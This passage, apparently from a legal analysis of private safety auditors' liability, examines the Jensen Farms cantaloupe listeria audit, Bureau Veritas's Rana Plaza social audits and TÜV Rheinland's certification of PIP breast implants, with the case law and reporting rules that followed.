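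The farm began shipping melons four days later, and the first known victim fell ill on 31 July. The cause was *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium especially dangerous to old people, pregnant women and people with weak immune systems. In its final count, given in *2011 Outbreak of Listeria Infections Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms* (2012), the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported 147 people ill in 28 states and 33 dead. One woman also had a miscarriage. Nearly all of the victims went to hospital, and half were 78 or older. Ten more infected people died, but health officials attributed those deaths to other causes.

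### Why the missing antimicrobial cost no points

DiIorio mentioned the wash water on the checklist as well as on the front page. Under item 1.4.8 he commented that the plant washed its melons "with water only", marked the item "N/A" and recorded that the score was "not affected". The victims' lawyers describe this in *The Primus Audit and its Failures and Victims' Allegation* (2014), a document on the Food Safety News site. Because a plant can't lose points on an item that doesn't apply to it, a farm that used chlorine at the wrong strength could presumably have scored worse than one that used none.

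Walzel, of the subcontractor, told congressional investigators that farms lost points for breaking the regulations of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) but not for ignoring its guidance. "Guidelines are opinions", he said, and "regulations are law". By that standard, using plain water broke no rule, because the FDA had no regulations specific to processing cantaloupes, only draft guidance from July 2009, as CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) reports.

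A percentage score also lets many small successes outweigh one serious failure. The rule on "egregious" failings was meant to prevent that, but it depended on the auditor recognising one. Trevor Suslow, an expert on melon safety whom Marler quotes, thought that DiIorio should have stopped the audit immediately and told the farm to stop operating. Suslow was speaking after the outbreak, when the danger was easier to see, and the FDA knew of no earlier American listeria outbreak from whole cantaloupes. But antimicrobials in wash water guard against bacteria in general, so DiIorio could recognise that the farm had removed a safeguard without foreseeing listeria, and he thought the fact important enough to put on the front page.

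But his note described the practice and hardly warned against it. The Jensens already knew they had stopped adding chlorine. They needed someone to tell them that this was dangerous, and DiIorio did not ask them to correct it, according to Food Safety News' *Congressional Probe Finds Many to Blame for Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak*. A buyer who saw the note in the report next to a score of 96% would reasonably have concluded that the auditor thought plain water was acceptable.

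### The audit's findings beside the FDA's

The FDA and Colorado officials inspected the plant on 10 September, less than seven weeks after the audit. Of 39 swabs from inside the plant, 13 tested positive for outbreak strains of listeria. A larger team returned later that month and also tested the fields. Every field sample was negative, so the FDA concluded in its *Environmental Assessment* (2011) that contamination had probably occurred in the packing plant and then spread in cold storage. Bill Marler's *Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak*, quoting *USA Today*, compares several of the checklist scores with the FDA's findings.

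| Subject | The July audit | What the FDA found |
|---|---|---|
| Floors | 10 of 10 points for good condition and no standing water | Water pooled beside the packing equipment, and samples from the pools contained listeria |
| Drains | 5 of 5 points | Staff could not reach the trench drain to clean it properly |
| Equipment | 10 of 10 points for a design that made cleaning easy | Parts seemed impossible to clean, and dirt remained after staff had dismantled and sanitised them |
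| Wash water | No antimicrobial, noted on the front page; no points lost | Officials later called the lack of chlorine a probable cause |

The wash water was the only harm the checklist didn't cover. The checklist covered floors, drains and equipment, and DiIorio gave all three full marks. His findings may differ from the FDA's partly because he came before the first shipments and the FDA came after weeks of packing, which is enough time for pools and dirt to build up. But an inaccessible drain and equipment that nobody can clean are design faults, and they were almost certainly there in July.

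It is also uncertain how much the missing antimicrobial mattered. The FDA's written assessment did not list it among the factors most likely to have caused the contamination. Agency officials later told congressional staff that the unchlorinated water and the equipment were two probable causes. So either a new clause on wash water or a stricter reading of the clauses DiIorio already had might have prevented the outbreak.

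### Primus's defence

Staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee interviewed the farmers, the distributor, the auditors and FDA officials, none of them under oath, and published their findings in January 2012. Robert Stovicek, the president of Primus, said the company checked whether clients met "current baseline industry standards" and did not push them towards best practice. He said that favouring some practices over others would make Primus "a rogue element", and that the company lacked the expertise to decide which ones the industry should adopt.

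This is partly right. An auditor who fails a farm for something other auditors accept is applying a rule of their own, and the farm will hire someone else. Experts can also disagree about the best way to wash a melon, and a company that audits thousands of farms could do a lot of damage by backing the wrong method.

But Primus did not need to choose between methods, because the FDA had already published its advice. FDA officials told the committee that the farm could probably have prevented the outbreak by following it. Even an auditor without the expertise to prescribe a remedy could have reported that the farm's wash water system did not meet the guidance, and left the farm and its distributor to decide what to do. Someone would have had to read the guidance, but that is reasonable to expect of a company that sells food-safety audits.

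Marler also quotes a Primus manual that told auditors to follow guidance from a reputable source where it was stricter than the checklist. This rule would be damaging if it already applied to DiIorio in July, but the version Marler quotes dates from November 2011, so it shows only that Primus could write such a rule.

The committee also obtained Primus's pass rates, which were 98.1% in 2008, 97.5% in 2009 and 98.7% in 2010. At 15,000 audits a year, that is about 200 to 375 failures. With so few failures, a distributor learned little from hearing that a farm had passed. The high rate doesn't prove that the audits were lax, because farms prepare for them and may postpone an audit they expect to fail. The committee's Democrats, however, suspected that the rate was high because farms chose and paid their auditors. They noted that a peanut processor and an egg producer had also received high ratings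 from private auditors shortly before outbreaks in 2009 and 2010.

Buyers responded faster than lawmakers. Frontera told the committee that many large retailers were now demanding tests of the melons for listeria and other pathogens, and Primus said customers were asking auditors to take swabs inside the plants.

### The advice about the hydrocooler

The Jensens told the committee that they had changed their equipment because of an auditor's comment. After the 2010 audit, they asked Walzel how they could make the plant safer. By their account, he replied that the hydrocooler's recirculating water was a potential "hot spot" for contamination and that they should consider other equipment. They talked to a local equipment broker and bought the potato washer.

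If this is what happened, Walzel identified a real hazard, because recirculated water can carry bacteria from one dirty melon to all the others. But the chlorine was there to control that risk, and the hydrocooler also cooled the fruit. His informal remark may therefore have helped create two new hazards when the brothers removed the hydrocooler. They lost the chlorine, and without the cooling, melons went into cold storage still warm from the field, which the FDA found could have produced condensation in which listeria thrives.

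The evidence for the story is mixed. Walzel told the committee that he couldn't remember making the recommendation. The brothers had an interest in sharing the blame, and they were facing criminal charges when they sued Primus in October 2013 (van Laack, 2013, *Jensen Farms Sues Auditor PrimusLabs*). They later pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and received five years' probation. Even in their version, Walzel criticised the old machine but did not choose the new one. Marler writes that Walzel recommended the potato washer itself, but he also gives the brothers' fuller account, which attributes the purchase to both Walzel's comments and the broker's input.

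Their complaint adds that Eric Jensen described the changes to DiIorio in 2011, including the removal of the hydrocooler, and that DiIorio did not object. The farmers may well have taken his silence as approval, since his colleague had criticised the previous machine. When an auditor comments informally on equipment one year, the client has reason to interpret a lack of comments the next year as approval.

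The hazard Walzel described in 2010 was real, so silence would not obviously have been better. He could have warned the brothers in writing that recirculated water spreads contamination if the chlorine fails, and told them to consult a specialist in melon processing before replacing anything. That would have conveyed the danger without suggesting a remedy he had not examined.

### Whether an auditor owes consumers a duty of care

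Victims and their families brought 66 claims in more than a dozen states. Primus asked almost every court to dismiss the claims against it, mainly arguing that it owed consumers no duty of care. It had no contract with them, and its lawyer told The Produce News, in *Courts begin to weigh in on PrimusLabs motions to dismiss*, that an auditor "has no control over sale or distribution of product".

The argument initially led to dismissals in California, Wyoming and Oklahoma. But Natural Products Insider reports that Judge David Miller in Colorado dismissed a widow's claim, then reinstated it on reconsideration. A federal court in eastern Oklahoma ruled in December 2013 that Primus owed the consumer no duty, but by March 2014 it was refusing to dismiss the same case. By the summer of 2014, Marler counted nine rulings for the victims and three for Primus.

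Most of the courts that ruled for the victims relied on section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law. It applies to anyone who provides a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. If they do the work carelessly and the third person suffers physical harm, they can be liable in any of three situations:

- the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
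- they had taken on a duty that the client owed to the third person;
- the harm occurred because the client or the third person relied on the work.

The *Findings & Recommendation* (2014) from the US District Court for the District of Montana applies this to Jerome Onsager, who died after eating a melon from a Walmart in Bozeman. Magistrate Judge Jeremiah Lynch compared Primus to an inspector who carelessly approves a telephone pole that later falls on a traveller. The telephone company owed the traveller a safe pole, and the inspector took on part of that duty. Similarly, a farm owes its customers safe food, and Primus had agreed to check that the farm was providing it. The farm had also relied on the audit when it sold its melons.

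Primus pointed to cases about accountants, who in Montana owe a duty to outsiders only if they knew that a particular party would rely on their work for a particular purpose. Lynch replied that those cases were about financial loss and that their narrow rule did not apply to bodily injury, so it didn't matter that Onsager had never seen the audit report. The rule that protects accountants from most strangers would therefore not protect people who audit for physical dangers.

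Another federal judge, in Indiana, refused to follow the Wyoming dismissal because it never mentioned section 324A. The US District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's *Opinion and Order* also rejects the argument that the harm was unforeseeable. According to the complaint, the audit was meant to keep contaminated melons away from consumers, and a consumer had died from eating one. Then, in October 2014, a Colorado judge allowed dozens more cases to proceed.

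None of these rulings found that Primus had been careless. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume that the facts in the complaint are true, and the complaints alleged that Primus had agreed to assess the plant against industry standards and FDA guidance. Primus maintained that its audit was much narrower, a disagreement that mattered most for the wash water. Section 324A requires auditors to take care in the work they undertake. The missing antimicrobial might have fallen outside Primus's duty if it had undertaken only to complete a checklist of regulations, but ignoring its absence was hard to defend if Primus had undertaken to check whether the food was safe. A jury would have had to decide what Primus had undertaken, and might have considered that the product was called a food-safety audit.

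No jury decided the civil cases. In February 2015, PrimusLabs (2015) announced that it had settled all of them before any trial began. The following month, a Denver judge approved settlements for the families of 30 of the 33 people who died, according to Insurance Journal (2015). The terms are confidential.

Money, as well as law, may explain the outcome. Lynch had reasoned that a duty to consumers would not burden auditors too heavily because they could "presumably" buy insurance. Primus had a $5 million policy that also paid its legal costs, and Marler estimated that it had already spent half of that trying to get the cases dismissed. The claims administrator in the farm's bankruptcy had valued 61 of the claims at about $45.6 million. Marler had reason to stress how little was left, but on those figures, winning at trial would have left most of the victims' losses unpaid unless money came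 from elsewhere.

### The FDA's rule for accredited auditors

In a law signed in 2011, before the outbreak, Congress told the FDA to set up an accreditation system for auditors of imported food. The agency issued the rules in November 2015, and they were still in force in July 2026. *Accreditation of Third-Party Certification Bodies To Conduct Food Safety Audits* (eCFR, 2015) includes one of the clearest duties to report harms that the audit standard doesn't cover.

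An auditor who finds something during the audit that "could cause or contribute to a serious risk" to people's health must tell their certification body immediately. Under section 1.656 of the rules, the certification body must then notify the FDA immediately, naming the facility and describing the condition. Next it must tell the facility, and then its own accreditor. It may tell all three at once if that is feasible, but it can't tell the facility before the FDA.

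Section 10A, by contrast, applies only to possible illegal acts and requires accountants to go through management and the board first. The food rule applies even if no one has broken a law, so Walzel's distinction between regulations and guidance would not excuse an auditor from it. The rule also covers consultative audits, which a company commissions for internal use when preparing for an official one. Otherwise, a company could use a consultative audit to find its worst problems in confidence.

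The rules require the certification body to make sure, before the audit, that it has the authority, by contract or otherwise, to notify the FDA. A client who hires an accredited auditor therefore knows from the start that confidentiality does not cover serious dangers.

An official audit report must also state whether the facility has significantly changed its buildings, processes or products in the previous two years, which would have drawn attention to the potato washer. An auditor who finds a deficiency may check that the facility has corrected it but must not recommend or help choose the correction. Walzel's remark about replacing the hydrocooler would probably have broken that rule.

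The notification rule still depends on what the auditor notices, because it applies to conditions the auditor "discovers". The audit has to be rigorous, but the legal requirements determine what it examines. An auditor who saw plain wash water and thought it harmless would send no notice. The wording does favour reporting in doubtful cases, because it covers any condition that "could" contribute to a serious risk. If DiIorio had been under this duty and had understood the hazard, the FDA would have heard about the water four days before the first melons left the farm.

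Section 1.656 would not have applied to the Jensen Farms auditor, however. The rules cover only foreign businesses in the supply chain for food sold in the United States, and only those that choose an audit under the scheme. These businesses can use the resulting certificates to get certain foods into the country or to qualify for a voluntary programme for importers. The rules do not cover farms in the United States or foreign farms that hire an ordinary private auditor. An auditor who found unchlorinated wash water at a Colorado packing plant today would have no duty under section 1.656 to tell anyone.

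## Rana Plaza: a building hazard excluded by contract

The judges who let the cantaloupe claims proceed had to assume that Primus had agreed to check the safety of the food. Survivors of the Rana Plaza building collapse in Bangladesh had a harder case against the French auditing firm Bureau Veritas, because its client had chosen an audit that did not cover the building.

### What Loblaw bought

Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer, sells clothes under the Joe Fresh label. From 2007 one of its suppliers passed orders to New Wave, a manufacturer with factories on several floors of Rana Plaza, near Dhaka. Loblaw knew of the arrangement, and by 2013 its orders made up about half of New Wave's work. Loblaw's code of conduct required suppliers and their subcontractors to obey local law and maintain "a safe and healthy workplace".

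In 2011 Loblaw hired Bureau Veritas to carry out social audits, which check how a factory treats its workers. According to Doorey's *Lost in Translation* (2025), the basic audit cost US$1,200, which the factory paid. It covered Loblaw's code, Bureau Veritas's own industry code, local employment and safety laws, and international labour standards. For another $2,000, Bureau Veritas would also have checked the building's construction and structural integrity, but Loblaw chose the basic audit.

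Bureau Veritas audited New Wave in February 2011 and in 2012, and recorded 30 violations. Both times the factory could not produce its licence, which the auditors rated at their second-highest risk level. In their 2011 report, the auditors also noted that a seventh storey was under construction and included photographs of floors the owner had added illegally. Neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas followed up on the violations.

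The auditors had therefore recorded two signs of trouble with the building, although Bureau Veritas never reported on whether it was structurally sound. A missing licence looks like a paperwork problem in a social audit, but together with the photographs of new floors, it gave the auditors reason to ask who had approved them. Bureau Veritas also sold a type of audit that might have answered that question.

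Rana Plaza was built in 2006 on a former pond, without proper approvals, as a six-storey building for shops and offices. It was too weak for the weight and vibration of factory machinery even before the owner added more floors. On 23 April 2013 people saw cracks in its columns, and officials ordered everyone out. The owner then announced that engineers had approved the building, and managers told the garment workers to come back. The next morning the power failed, diesel generators started up on the upper floors, and the building collapsed. The collapse killed 1,130 people and seriously injured 2,520, according to the figures the Canadian courts used.

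Loblaw had replaced Bureau Veritas with another auditor, Intertek, that January. Intertek's first audit of New Wave was due on the day of the collapse. On 2 May, Loblaw's chairman told shareholders that the company's audits did not cover structural integrity and that "workers were exposed to unacceptable risk".

The risk was well known by then. Two other garment factory buildings had collapsed, killing 65 people in 2005 and 22 in 2006, and since 2010 unions and campaign groups had been asking foreign buyers to support structural inspections.

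### The claim in *Das v. George Weston Limited*

In April 2015 three injured workers, and a man who had lost two children and a daughter-in-law, sued Loblaw, related companies and Bureau Veritas in Ontario. They wanted to represent everyone who was in the building when it fell, and they sought about C$2 billion.

They sued Bureau Veritas for negligence, arguing that it should have inspected the structure and reported any danger to Loblaw. They also argued that, if the contract did not cover the structure, Bureau Veritas should have advised Loblaw to widen the contract. Giving that advice is much easier for an auditor than inspecting a structure, and Bureau Veritas had seen the site and knew what the basic audit left out. But it also sold a more expensive audit, and a client who is told after every visit to buy more auditing will soon ignore the advice.

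The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, which required them to show that it was "plain and obvious" the claim would fail. The courts therefore never heard evidence on how carefully Bureau Veritas had done its work. Justice Paul Perell of the Ontario Superior Court dismissed the case in July 2017, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in December 2018. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the plaintiffs' appeal in 2019. Perell also ordered the plaintiffs to pay more than C$2 million of the defendants' legal costs. *Applying Foreign Law in Canadian Class Actions* (Veel, 2019) notes that the Court of Appeal cut this sum by 30% because the case had raised matters of public interest.

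Most of the claims failed because they were late. The plaintiffs had filed two days before the second anniversary of the collapse, which would have met Ontario's two-year limit. But both courts held that the law of Bangladesh applied, and it allows one year for claims of personal injury or wrongful death. That limit did not bar claims by people who had been minors at the time. Some of the workers probably were, since 14-year-olds can work in Bangladesh, so the courts still had to consider whether the defendants owed them a duty of care. Bangladeshi courts had never decided such a case and look to English decisions when a claim is new, so the two Canadian courts had to work out what English law would require of a French auditor in Bangladesh. Perell added that the claim would fail under Ontario law too.

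### Why the courts found no duty

English law does not usually make people liable for failing to protect others from harm by a third party. One exception is assumption of responsibility, which applies when the defendant took on the job of preventing the harm, the claimant reasonably relied on that, and it is fair to impose a duty. Verbruggen (2022), in *Tort Liability of Private Safety Auditors in Global Value Chains*, argues that whether this exception applies to private auditors depends mainly on the contract, which determines what the auditor checks, when and for whom.

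Perell held that Bureau Veritas's contract for a social audit limited any duty the company owed. On appeal, the plaintiffs cited *Clay v. Crump* (1964), in which an architect accepted someone else's opinion that a wall was safe and was held liable when it fell on a workman. Justice Kathryn Feldman replied that the architect had been careless in a job he had agreed to do, whereas Bureau Veritas had never agreed to inspect the structure. According to a summary in Law Times, the court knew of no case in which a service provider owed outsiders work beyond what it had been hired to do.

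Bureau Veritas conceded that it would owe the workers a duty if its careless audit of something within its contract led to their injury, whereas Primus had denied owing consumers any duty at all. The concession doesn't bind other auditors, but it is hard to see how a court could limit the duty to what the contract covers and then find no duty there. If an auditor had passed a locked fire exit that its contract required it to check, the dispute would have been about whether it was careless.

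The judges gave different reasons for finding that the workers had not relied on Bureau Veritas. Perell thought that the workers, many of them illiterate, would not have known about the audits and would have come to work anyway. Feldman reasoned that nobody could rely on Bureau Veritas for structural safety because it had not taken on that responsibility. Verbruggen prefers Feldman's reasoning, and it is better, because Perell's would best protect an auditor from lawsuits when workers know least about what it does. English courts have been less demanding about reliance. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), the court held that an aircraft inspector owed a duty to a passenger injured in a crash, because passengers are entitled to assume that inspectors have been careful. Similarly, in the cantaloupe cases, a shopper's family could sue over an audit report the shopper had never seen.

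The plaintiffs did better on foreseeability. Under Ontario law, Perell accepted that harm to the workers was foreseeable in the claim against Bureau Veritas but not in the one against Loblaw. This is odd, because Loblaw had chosen the narrower audit and knew that factories in Bangladesh had collapsed before. Perell gave no reasons for the finding about Bureau Veritas. Doorey suggests that Perell may have thought serious harm could follow from a careless audit, or from failing to carry out a structural audit or at least recommend one. If Perell had the recommendation in mind, the argument that Bureau Veritas should have advised its client met the first requirement, foreseeability. It still failed, because foreseeing a danger does not by itself create a duty to prevent it.

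Perell treated the case as one about an omission, since neither defendant had made the building unsafe. The plaintiffs compared Bureau Veritas to government inspectors, whom Canadian courts have sometimes held to a duty of care. Agarwal, Beaulne and Schiff (2017), whose law firm represented Bureau Veritas, report in *Corporate Social Responsibility and the Rana Plaza Class Action* that Perell rejected the comparison. He reasoned that citizens may reasonably expect public officials to inspect buildings, but the workers had no grounds to expect it of a private firm with a limited contract.

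The plaintiffs had a better reply in their claim against Loblaw, alleging that its low prices and tight deadlines, including one for 24,000 pairs of boys' trousers, had pushed managers to call workers back into a cracked building. To make a similar argument about Bureau Veritas, they would have had to show that its audits encouraged Loblaw to keep placing orders, but reports that listed 30 violations gave Loblaw little reason to do so.

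Perell also worried that imposing a duty would lead to a "massive extension of liability" for businesses with foreign suppliers, as quoted by the law firm Siskinds. He thought companies might stop adopting codes of conduct if doing so exposed them to claims. Doorey objects that a code nobody enforces mainly benefits the company that publishes it. The worry about liability is more convincing for an auditor who charges $1,200 and faces claims from everyone in an eight-storey building, although Verbruggen points out that auditors often make the audited factory promise to cover their liabilities.

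### If an auditor had seen the cracks

People noticed the cracks at Rana Plaza the day before it fell, months after Bureau Veritas had finished its last audit. The courts therefore did not have to decide what an auditor should do about a visible danger that its contract did not cover. They held that any duty would not last long after the contract ended. Verbruggen thinks it could last longer for features that rarely change, such as a missing fire exit.

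Suppose an auditor had seen cracked columns in 2012 and left them out of the report. *Marc Rich* (1995) would not be much help as a defence. In that case, a surveyor saw cracks in a ship's hull and let it continue its voyage with temporary repairs. The ship sank, and the House of Lords held that the surveyor's employer owed no duty to the cargo owners. But the decision depended on how shipping contracts and insurance divide property losses, and English courts have since declined to apply it to personal injury.

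*Sutradhar* (2006) is closer to an audit with a narrow scope. A British research body tested well water in Bangladesh, but not for arsenic, and did not mention this in its report. A man who said arsenic had poisoned him sued and lost, because the researchers had no control over the water supply and no responsibility for it. The case did not involve researchers who found arsenic and failed to report it.

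Even an auditor who knows of a danger may have no legal duty to act on it. The law doesn't generally require a passer-by to rescue a stranger, and Canada's highest court has held that seeing someone in danger does not in itself create a duty to help. An auditor's position is somewhat different, because the factory has paid for the visit, its purpose is to check on the workers' conditions, and the people at risk are present. A duty limited to dangers the auditor had seen would also answer part of Perell's concern about open-ended liability. But an auditor can't close a factory, and this lack of control is still an obstacle to finding a duty. Verbruggen suggests that control over a danger, or responsibility for it, might arise incidentally as well as from a contract, but he cites no case in which an auditor became liable that way.

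The workers would probably do better to sue over what the auditor did write. If the auditor reported that the factory provided a safe and healthy workplace while knowing that its columns were cracking, the report would be a half-truth like the footnote in the Continental Vending case. The claim would be about careless work within the contract, where Bureau Veritas conceded that it would owe a duty. The auditor could answer that the client knew the audit excluded the structure. That answer would be stronger if the exclusion appeared next to the safety finding in the report.

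The client might have a claim as well. English courts have held that a professional hired for a limited task must still tell the client about a risk they become aware of while doing it. In *Credit Lyonnais v. Russell Jones & Walker* (2002), a case about solicitors, the judge gave the example of a dentist who is treating one tooth and notices that the next one needs attention. The professional has to report such a risk but doesn't have to look for it, which fits the cracked column well. But this duty protects the client against its own losses, and a worker could not sue for a breach of it. In a case about breast implants, the European Court of Justice has considered what certifiers must do once they have warning signs.

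### Other theories of liability

Victims had brought only two legal claims against social-audit firms by September 2021, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audit liability* (2021). One concerned Rana Plaza. The other was a criminal complaint in Italy against RINA, which had certified a factory in Karachi weeks before a fire killed more than 250 workers there. Neither claim led to a finding of liability, so the Centre, which campaigns for companies to answer for abuses, set out other legal routes.

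French tort law lets outsiders sue if someone's breach of a contract injures them, so workers could sue an auditor for failing to do what it had promised its client in the audit contract. In Germany, lawyers could argue that an employer's duty to keep workers safe passes to the auditor when the employer delegates part of that duty.

In common-law countries, auditors might be liable to workers on more than one basis. Van Ho and Terwindt (2019), in *Assessing the Duty of Care for Social Auditors*, argue that English law already imposes a robust duty of care on social auditors towards workers, and that this duty should be broader than that of financial auditors. Another proposal builds on *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), in which the UK Supreme Court allowed Zambian villagers to sue a British parent company over pollution from its subsidiary's mine. By analogy, an auditor might be liable if it effectively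 set a factory's safety policies.

The law firm Travers Smith, in *Social Auditor Accountability*, doubts that these theories would work in England. Workers would struggle to prove that they relied on an audit, and auditors seldom control what a factory does. English law also gives outsiders rights under a contract only if the contract identifies them. The firm thinks legislators should decide whether to extend liability this far, because judges who did so would be acting as regulators. Verbruggen favours holding auditors liable for careless work but rejects the comparison with financial auditors, because cases about financial auditors concern lost money.

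French and German law may not apply. European Union rules usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, as Glinski and Rott (2018) discuss in *Certification Organisations in Transnational Value Chains*. For a factory in Dhaka, the claimant would again have to rely on the law of Bangladesh and the English cases.

These theories also do little about uncovered harms, because most of them depend on what the auditor agreed to do. If the contract excludes the building's structure, an auditor who ignores it has not broken the contract, and the employer has not delegated structural safety to anyone. Campaigners ran into this problem when they complained in Germany about TÜV Rheinland, whose Indian subsidiary had also carried out a social audit at Rana Plaza. The government office that handles complaints under international guidelines for companies found that structural safety was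 outside the audit's scope. Germany's economics ministry did acknowledge that social audits in the textile industry needed reform, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Beyond social auditing*.

France's 2017 law on corporate due diligence may be more useful. It requires very large companies to identify and prevent serious harm connected with their business. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Who Audits the Auditor?* argues that the law makes large French audit firms liable to people their activities injure. A client can't remove a statutory duty by ordering a cheaper audit. Victims would still have to link their injuries to the auditor's failure, which is difficult when the auditor did not create the hazard.

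### The Bangladesh Accord

In *Liability of Social Auditors in the Textile Industry*, Terwindt and Saage-Maass (2016) support holding auditors liable but consider audits a diagnostic tool at best. They argue that real monitoring requires trade unions and effective state inspection. The agreement that brands and unions made after the collapse gave roles to both unions and engineers.

Campaigners had nearly secured an agreement on building inspections in 2012, when PVH and Tchibo signed a plan that needed four more large buyers to take effect, but no others joined. A meeting to revive the plan had already been scheduled for 29 April 2013 when Rana Plaza fell five days before it. In May, Loblaw and other companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding contract between clothing companies and two international union federations, with arbitration to settle disputes.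 The Accord required engineers to inspect the structure, wiring and fire safety of the factories it covered, so individual buyers could no longer save money by leaving the building out of inspections.

The Accord also specified who would learn the results. Ordinarily, inspectors had two weeks to send a written report to the factory's managers, its health and safety committee, workers' representatives and the companies that had signed. The Accord's steering committee then had to publish the report within six weeks. If inspectors found a severe and imminent danger to workers, they had to immediately tell the managers, the safety committee, the workers' representatives, the steering committee and the signatory unions, and direct a repair plan. As under the FDA's rule for accredited food auditors, confidentiality did not prevent disclosure, because the companies had agreed to it in advance. The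 government kept the power to close a building, so the Accord's engineers referred the most dangerous ones to an official review panel, which could recommend evacuation.

Warning managers alone had failed at Rana Plaza, where they knew about the cracks and the evacuation order but sent people back in. The Accord therefore gave workers the right to refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe, without losing pay. Buyers had to require factories to keep paying workers for up to six months while they were closed for repairs, and had to stop ordering from factories that refused to cooperate. The brands and unions renewed the agreement in 2018, and a Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in 2020.

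## PIP breast implants: what a certifier owes once there are warning signs

The survivors of Rana Plaza sued over an audit contract that excluded the building. Women with breast implants from the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had a stronger legal position, because European law set the certifier's duties and a contract could not reduce them. The certifier, the German testing group TÜV Rheinland (separate from TÜV SÜD, the company in the Brumadinho dam case), approved PIP's quality system while PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone. Courts in France and Germany spent more than a decade considering whether it should have noticed.

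### The work of a notified body

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies decide whether high-risk medical devices can go on sale. National governments designate these companies and notify the European Commission. A manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body. Once that body approves a device, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU.

PIP came under a 1993 directive on medical devices. From 2003 breast implants were in class III, the category for the riskiest devices. The notified body examined the design dossier for class III devices, which describes the product and its materials. It also audited the manufacturer's quality system (the procedures meant to ensure that each implant matched the approved design) and had to keep checking that the manufacturer followed it.

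If the manufacturer no longer met the requirements and did not correct the problem, the notified body had to restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate and tell the national authority. Bureau Veritas had no comparable duty to tell an authority about Rana Plaza.

### How PIP passed its audits

TÜV Rheinland had approved implants filled with a medical-grade gel. PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone, which nobody had approved for use in the human body. It sold nearly a million implants containing defective gel between 2001 and 2010, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. In another report, the newspaper said about 30,000 women in France and 300,000 worldwide had PIP implants. The French health products agency recorded more than 7,500 ruptures.

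TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010, and always announced its visits. Before each visit, PIP switched production to the approved gel and hid all traces of the industrial silicone. It then showed the auditors paperwork for the approved gel only. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010. A court later sentenced the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison, partly for defrauding the certifier, as TÜV Rheinland points out in its account of the case.

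### The ruling in *Schmitt*

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The second held that a notified body's work is not meant to protect patients, and that announced visits are enough if nothing looks suspicious. Schmitt appealed to the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, which asked the EU's top court what the directive required.

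In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union concluded from the directive's text that notified bodies had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. The directive obliged them to inspect the manufacturer's premises and to return periodically. It said that they "may" visit unannounced and carry out tests, and it let them demand any information they needed.

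Several parties argued that using these powers was therefore optional. The judges accepted that notified bodies need some discretion, since the law requires them to be independent and expert. But notified bodies must also decide whether a certificate should remain in force, and they cannot do that if they are free to ignore evidence against the device. The judges reasoned that unlimited discretion would make the duty to withdraw certificates "a dead letter".

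The judges concluded that notified bodies must act with all due diligence and stay alert. Once there is evidence that a device may not comply with the directive, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The judges did not list those steps, so a notified body that still has doubts after one check can't defend itself just by saying that it did the check.

The EU Court of Justice also disagreed with the German appeal court about whom the system protects, holding that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who receive the devices. But the directive did not say when those people could claim compensation, so national law had to decide. National courts must treat such claims no less favourably than similar domestic ones, and must not make compensation practically impossible to obtain.

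### A duty that begins with evidence

If notified bodies had an unlimited duty to investigate, they would have to treat every client as a possible fraudster. They would read all the invoices and cut open implants even at factories where nothing was wrong, and manufacturers would pay for the work. A clever fraud might still succeed, and the notified body would come close to insuring its clients' honesty, as the Ninth Circuit feared would happen to accountants. But if notified bodies had no duty to investigate, one could see drums of the wrong gel, ask no questions and renew the certificate.

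The ruling in *Schmitt* allows certifiers to trust a manufacturer at first. Eleanor Sharpston, the Advocate General who advised the judges, thought a notified body may normally presume that a manufacturer follows its approved system, according to a summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Evidence of a problem ends that presumption. Judge Friendly had reasoned similarly about accountants who suspect a company's managers. But the accountants in the Continental Vending case knew about the looting, whereas a notified body must act on evidence that a device *may* not comply.

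The rule could still reward a certifier for not looking for evidence, but the duty to stay alert during required visits reduces this problem. The judges did not say whether a certifier has "evidence" if its auditors have seen two sets of figures but never compared them, a question that became important in France.

### The German courts find no warning signs

The Bundesgerichtshof's *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017) applied the European ruling in June 2017, and Schmitt lost. Her lawyers had pointed to several possible warning signs, and the court rejected each of them:

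- An American regulator had issued a warning in 2001, but it concerned implants filled with salt water, and TÜV Rheinland had learned of it only in 2011.
- A British report from December 2000 was about alternative filling materials and did not question PIP's reliability.
- The French regulator had allegedly shown from 2002 that PIP needed special monitoring, but Schmitt's lawyers had raised this too late.
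- Silicone implants were high-risk products, and a manufacturer could easily swap the filling without anyone noticing. The court considered this an abstract danger, present with any such implant, and held that it did not oblige the certifier to take special measures.

The last point is the most useful for other kinds of audit. Knowing that a type of fraud is possible and would be serious is different from having evidence that this client is committing it. If that knowledge were enough, the duty would begin on the first day of every audit of a dangerous product, and the European ruling that there is no general duty to look would have no effect.

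The court had to accept the lower court's finding that TÜV Rheinland had no reason for suspicion before December 2008, so it did not decide whether patients could ever sue a notified body. The Bundesgerichtshof (2020) held that they could, in a case that a health insurer brought over the cost of replacement operations for 26 women. A notified body that carelessly broke the law on medical devices could owe patients damages because that law protected them, even though the certifier's contract with PIP did not.

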